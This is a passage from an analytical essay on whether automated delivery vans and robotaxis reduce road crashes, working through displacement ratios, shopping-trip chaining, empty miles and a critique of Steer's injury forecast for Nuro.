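Simulations tend to find far larger benefits. Stinson, Enam and colleagues (2019) modelled online shopping across a whole city and found that it increased parcel-truck trips but reduced total mileage, because people made fewer shopping trips. Argonne National Laboratory's *E-Commerce* (2021) estimates that net mileage in Chicago would fall by 34–56% if households went from one delivery a week to three or five. Argonne applies this figure to the whole metropolitan area, but shopping trips make up only about 7% of all mileage, so the percentages must refer to driving for shopping and delivery. As a share of all traffic, the reduction would be roughly 2–4%.

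The Chicago result depends heavily on two distances. In slides from the previous year, Argonne National Laboratory (2020) put a shopping trip at 7 to 8 miles each way and an extra stop on a delivery route at 0.4 miles. A delivery that replaces such a trip removes about 15 miles of driving and adds 0.4, a displacement ratio of more than 37. At that ratio, an automated van would reduce crashes even if it crashed ten times as often per mile as a human driver.

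Shoppers rarely save the full 15 miles, though. *A Better Understanding of Shopping Travel in the United States* (Bhagat Conway, 2023) examined a travel survey of 4,184 households in North Carolina and found that 70% of outings with a shopping stop also included some other errand. The study removed the shopping stops from each person's day and recalculated the route. If someone buys milk on the way home from work, removing that stop saves only the detour. On average, households would have saved about half the distance estimated by assuming a round trip from home to every shop. The study recommends multiplying the round-trip distance by 0.42 when detailed data are unavailable. The survey covered only weekdays in one region, and people may make more dedicated shopping trips at weekends, which would raise the factor.

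The displacement ratio for shopping is therefore the product of several assumptions:

d = share of deliveries that save a car trip × miles saved per trip ÷ automated miles per delivery

In the next table, they change one at a time. The distances come from the Chicago, North Carolina and Portland State work. The 50% is a guess based loosely on the Berkeley survey.

| Assumptions | Share that save a car trip | Miles saved per trip | Automated miles per delivery | Displacement ratio |
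|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each delivery replaces a round trip and adds one stop to a van's route | 100% | 15 | 0.4 | 37.5 |
| The same, but shoppers combine errands | 100% | 6.3 | 0.4 | 16 |
| The same, but only half of deliveries save a trip | 50% | 6.3 | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| The same, but in small vehicles from a depot | 50% | 6.3 | 1.32 | 2.4 |
| The same, but one order at a time from the shop | 50% | 6.3 | 15 | 0.21 |

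The first four rows are well above 0.32, so an automated fleet that combines orders could reduce crashes even if many of its deliveries save no trip. The last row is below 0.32. A vehicle that carries one order at a time has to make a full round trip for each order, whereas the customer might have stopped at the shop on the way home. With the 0.42 factor, the ratio for such a service cannot exceed 0.42 even if every delivery saves a car trip.

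Differences in how much driving deliveries replace probably explain much of the disagreement in the research. *Vehicle Miles Traveled and Environmental Impacts from On-Demand Delivery* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found that most comparisons of online and in-store shopping assume that a delivery replaces a trip. One Finnish study that made this assumption for every customer found 53–92% less driving, or displacement ratios (miles of driving replaced per delivery mile) of about 2 to 12. The ratio also depends on where people live. Replacing shopping trips with deliveries cut mileage by 20% in Seattle and by up to 85% in most of the surrounding rural areas, or ratios of 1.25 and nearly 7. If only half of the deliveries saved a trip, Seattle's ratio would drop to about 0.6, and an automated van with 0.8 times the human crash rate would increase crashes there.

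Promising delivery within an hour makes it harder to combine orders, which moves a fleet towards the bottom of the table. Returns also matter, because a customer who drives to a shop to return shoes makes the trip that the delivery was supposed to save.

The benefit can disappear when researchers allow for more people combining grocery shopping with other trips. Streetsblog California (2023) describes a Seattle grocery study that did not assume special trips to the supermarket, in which vehicle hours fell by up to 4.2% or rose by up to 6.3%, depending on the scenario. In another Seattle result, included in Liu and colleagues' review, only 36% of grocery trips went straight to the shop and back, and delivery brought no benefit unless the groceries came from the nearest store.

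A retailer could measure the ratio much more directly than any of these studies did. It could offer free automated delivery to a random half of the households that sign up in a town, then compare the two groups' odometer readings after six months. The difference would account for trips people forget, trips they add and errands they combine. Adding the mileage of any delivery vans the service replaced would provide most of the data for the formula.

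### Cheaper travel and empty miles

Automation could also increase driving by making it cheaper or less tiring. Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined about 25 earlier studies and found that automated vehicles would increase total mileage by 5.95% on average. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) gives separate averages of 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for private ones. The studies mainly concern travel by people, who might commute farther or send an empty car home to park. For delivery, they are evidence that lower costs can increase driving, but the average of about 6% doesn't apply.

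Whether a 6% rise in total mileage would increase crashes depends on how many of the miles are automated. If automated cars replaced every human driver, the displacement ratio would be 1 ÷ 1.06, or 0.94. At a rate ratio of 0.32, crashes would fall by 66%, compared with 68% if mileage stayed the same, so the extra driving would mainly be a congestion problem. If automated vehicles drove only 8 miles for every 100 that people drive today, and total mileage still rose by 6%, they would replace only 2 human miles. The displacement ratio would then be 0.25, and crashes would rise slightly.

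Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of the studies in the meta-analysis are simulations, often based on travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. Many assume that automated travel will feel cheaper and less burdensome, which makes it almost inevitable that they will predict an increase in mileage. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to simulations that assume every delivery replaces a trip. Riggs prefers operating data, and notes that the share of Waymo's miles driven without passengers has fallen from about 63% to 44% since 2023.

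That improvement may have stalled. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles of Waymo's driving in California to the end of 2025 and found that the cars carried a passenger for 54% of those miles. The monthly share stayed between 55% and 57% from mid-2025 onwards. The empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8, but the decline slowed towards the end.

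Empty miles add crash risk but replace no human driving, so they reduce the displacement ratio. If every Waymo passenger would otherwise have driven the same route, each automated mile would remove 0.54 human miles. At a rate ratio of 0.32, crashes would then fall if more than about 60% of passengers would otherwise have driven. If the passengers would have taken an Uber instead, the displacement ratio is closer to 0.9, because human ride-hail drivers also cover over 40% of their miles without a passenger.

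Streetsblog USA's *Study* reports that Naz and Mattingly's team warned that empty vehicles could as much as double the miles driven in an average city. Waymo's record doesn't support such a large increase for a taxi service that pays for its own empty miles. A delivery vehicle that takes one order from a shop and returns with nothing is empty for half its journey, so its operator should report total miles per order, not just the distance to the customer.

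### Couriers on bicycles

Many of the deliveries that automated vehicles take over would otherwise have gone by bicycle, especially restaurant meals in city centres. Replacing a bicycle delivery removes no car or van miles, so its displacement ratio is 0 in a calculation that counts only motor traffic. But cycling those miles also carries risk, mostly to the rider, and the formula should include that risk.

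Suppose an automated vehicle causes 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, an invented figure, and replaces a bicycle mile for mile. The total death rate for those deliveries falls by 95%, from the US cyclists' 8.65 to 0.4, but the rate for people other than the courier probably rises. A city could reasonably count couriers' lives and still keep the vehicles off streets where they would endanger residents.

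The reduction is smaller if the courier's next job also involves riding or driving. The automated vehicle also drives among the remaining cyclists. A larger vehicle that has to detour round a one-way system may drive 1.5 miles to replace 1 mile of cycling, which would lower the ratio to 0.67. The detour makes little difference if the comparison includes the courier's own risk, but it raises the risk the vehicle poses to everyone else by half.

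### The forecast of 348,000 injuries

Steer's *Economic Impacts of Autonomous Delivery Services in the US* (2020) contains the best-known estimate of how many injuries automated delivery could prevent. Nuro commissioned the study from Steer, a transport consultancy, which describes its work as independent. In the central scenario, automated delivery prevents 348,000 injuries and 4,800 deaths in the United States between 2025 and 2035. By 2035, it replaces 23% of the miles people drive for shopping and errands.

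Most of these savings have little to do with safer driving. Steer attributes about 316,000 of the injuries to "economies of batching", meaning that one vehicle carries several orders, and only 32,500 to the technology itself. The automated vehicles drive 653 billion miles, and batching saves 245 billion, so they replace about 898 billion miles of car travel:

d = 898 ÷ 653 ≈ 1.38

Steer uses an injury rate of 128.7 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would injure about 840,000 people over 653 billion miles. Preventing 32,500 of those injuries is a reduction of less than 4%, which implies a rate ratio of about 0.96. Putting both numbers into the formula gives back the forecast:

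840,000 × (0.96 − 1.38) ≈ −350,000

Steer's arithmetic is consistent, but it assumed that each automated mile driven replaces between 1 and 2 car miles, based on interviews and existing pooled services. This assumption rules out any increase in driving in the model. Steer also assumed 1.0 orders per trip in 2025, rising to 1.6 in 2035, and that every automated delivery replaces travel by car. The model leaves out trips on foot, by bicycle and by public transport.

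The safety benefit implied by Steer's estimates looks too small. Steer started from research suggesting that crashes fall by 6% when automated vehicles make up 10% of all vehicles. If the whole reduction came from the automated vehicles' own driving, they would crash about 60% less often than the cars they replaced. Steer doubled the effect because delivery vehicles have no occupants. It then seems to have applied the resulting percentages only to the miles that delivery vehicles drive, although the percentages describe all traffic. That would explain why optimistic assumptions led to a modest benefit per mile.

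The table shows the forecast with other values. The lower displacement ratio assumes that only half of the deliveries replace a car trip. The lower rate ratio is Waymo's for crashes, and it may not hold for injuries or for delivery vehicles.

| Rate ratio | Displacement ratio | Change in injuries, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (Steer) | 1.38 (Steer) | 348,000 fewer |
| 0.96 | 0.69 | 230,000 more |
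| 0.32 | 1.38 | 887,000 fewer |
| 0.32 | 0.69 | 309,000 fewer |

At Steer's rate ratio, the benefit disappears if 30% of deliveries replace no car trip. With a crash rate like Waymo's, the fleet would still prevent about 309,000 injuries if half of deliveries replaced no car trip. The forecast could therefore turn out to be roughly right because the vehicles have a low crash rate, rather than because they reduce driving.

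Steer's injury rate is too high because it divides the 2.7 million people injured on US roads in 2017 by a mileage that works out at about 2.1 trillion, when the national total was about 3.2 trillion. Steer probably counted injuries from all traffic but miles from private cars only. Its death rate, 1.8 per 100 million miles, is also about one and a half times the official rate for that year. Correcting the mileage lowers the injury forecast by a third, to about 230,000, before any change to the other assumptions.

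The fleet is also far behind schedule. The forecast depended on having 330,000 automated delivery vehicles in the United States in 2025 and 3.1 million by 2035. Nuro itself now mainly licenses its software. The number of vehicles changes only M in the formula, so a slower start reduces the size of any benefit but doesn't affect whether there is one.

Cheaper delivery could also reduce the displacement ratio over time. Steer notes that grocery delivery added $10–20 to an order at the time, and that Nuro wanted to make delivery free for customers. Nuro's head of policy, Matthew Lipka, told Smart Cities Dive that automated delivery could help people who have no affordable way to reach a grocery store. Many of those people don't drive to the shop now, so delivering to them adds automated miles but removes few car miles. That may well be worth a small additional risk, because fresh food delivered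 to the door greatly helps a household without a car. But this benefit differs from the one Steer calculated, and a company can't count the same delivery as both new access to food and an avoided car trip.

Forecasts for heavy trucks depend less on the displacement ratio, because a driverless tractor-trailer carries about the same load as one with a driver. Just Auto reports an estimate that technology like Aurora's could prevent up to 490 deaths and 8,800 injuries a year by 2035. The 490 deaths are about 9% of those in US large-truck crashes in 2024. But cheaper trucking could increase traffic. Jennings and Figliozzi cite an economic model by Aboulkacem and Combes in which full automation leads to more trucks and smaller shipments. If driverless trucks had a rate ratio of 0.8, driving 25% more miles than the trucks they replaced would cancel the safety benefit.
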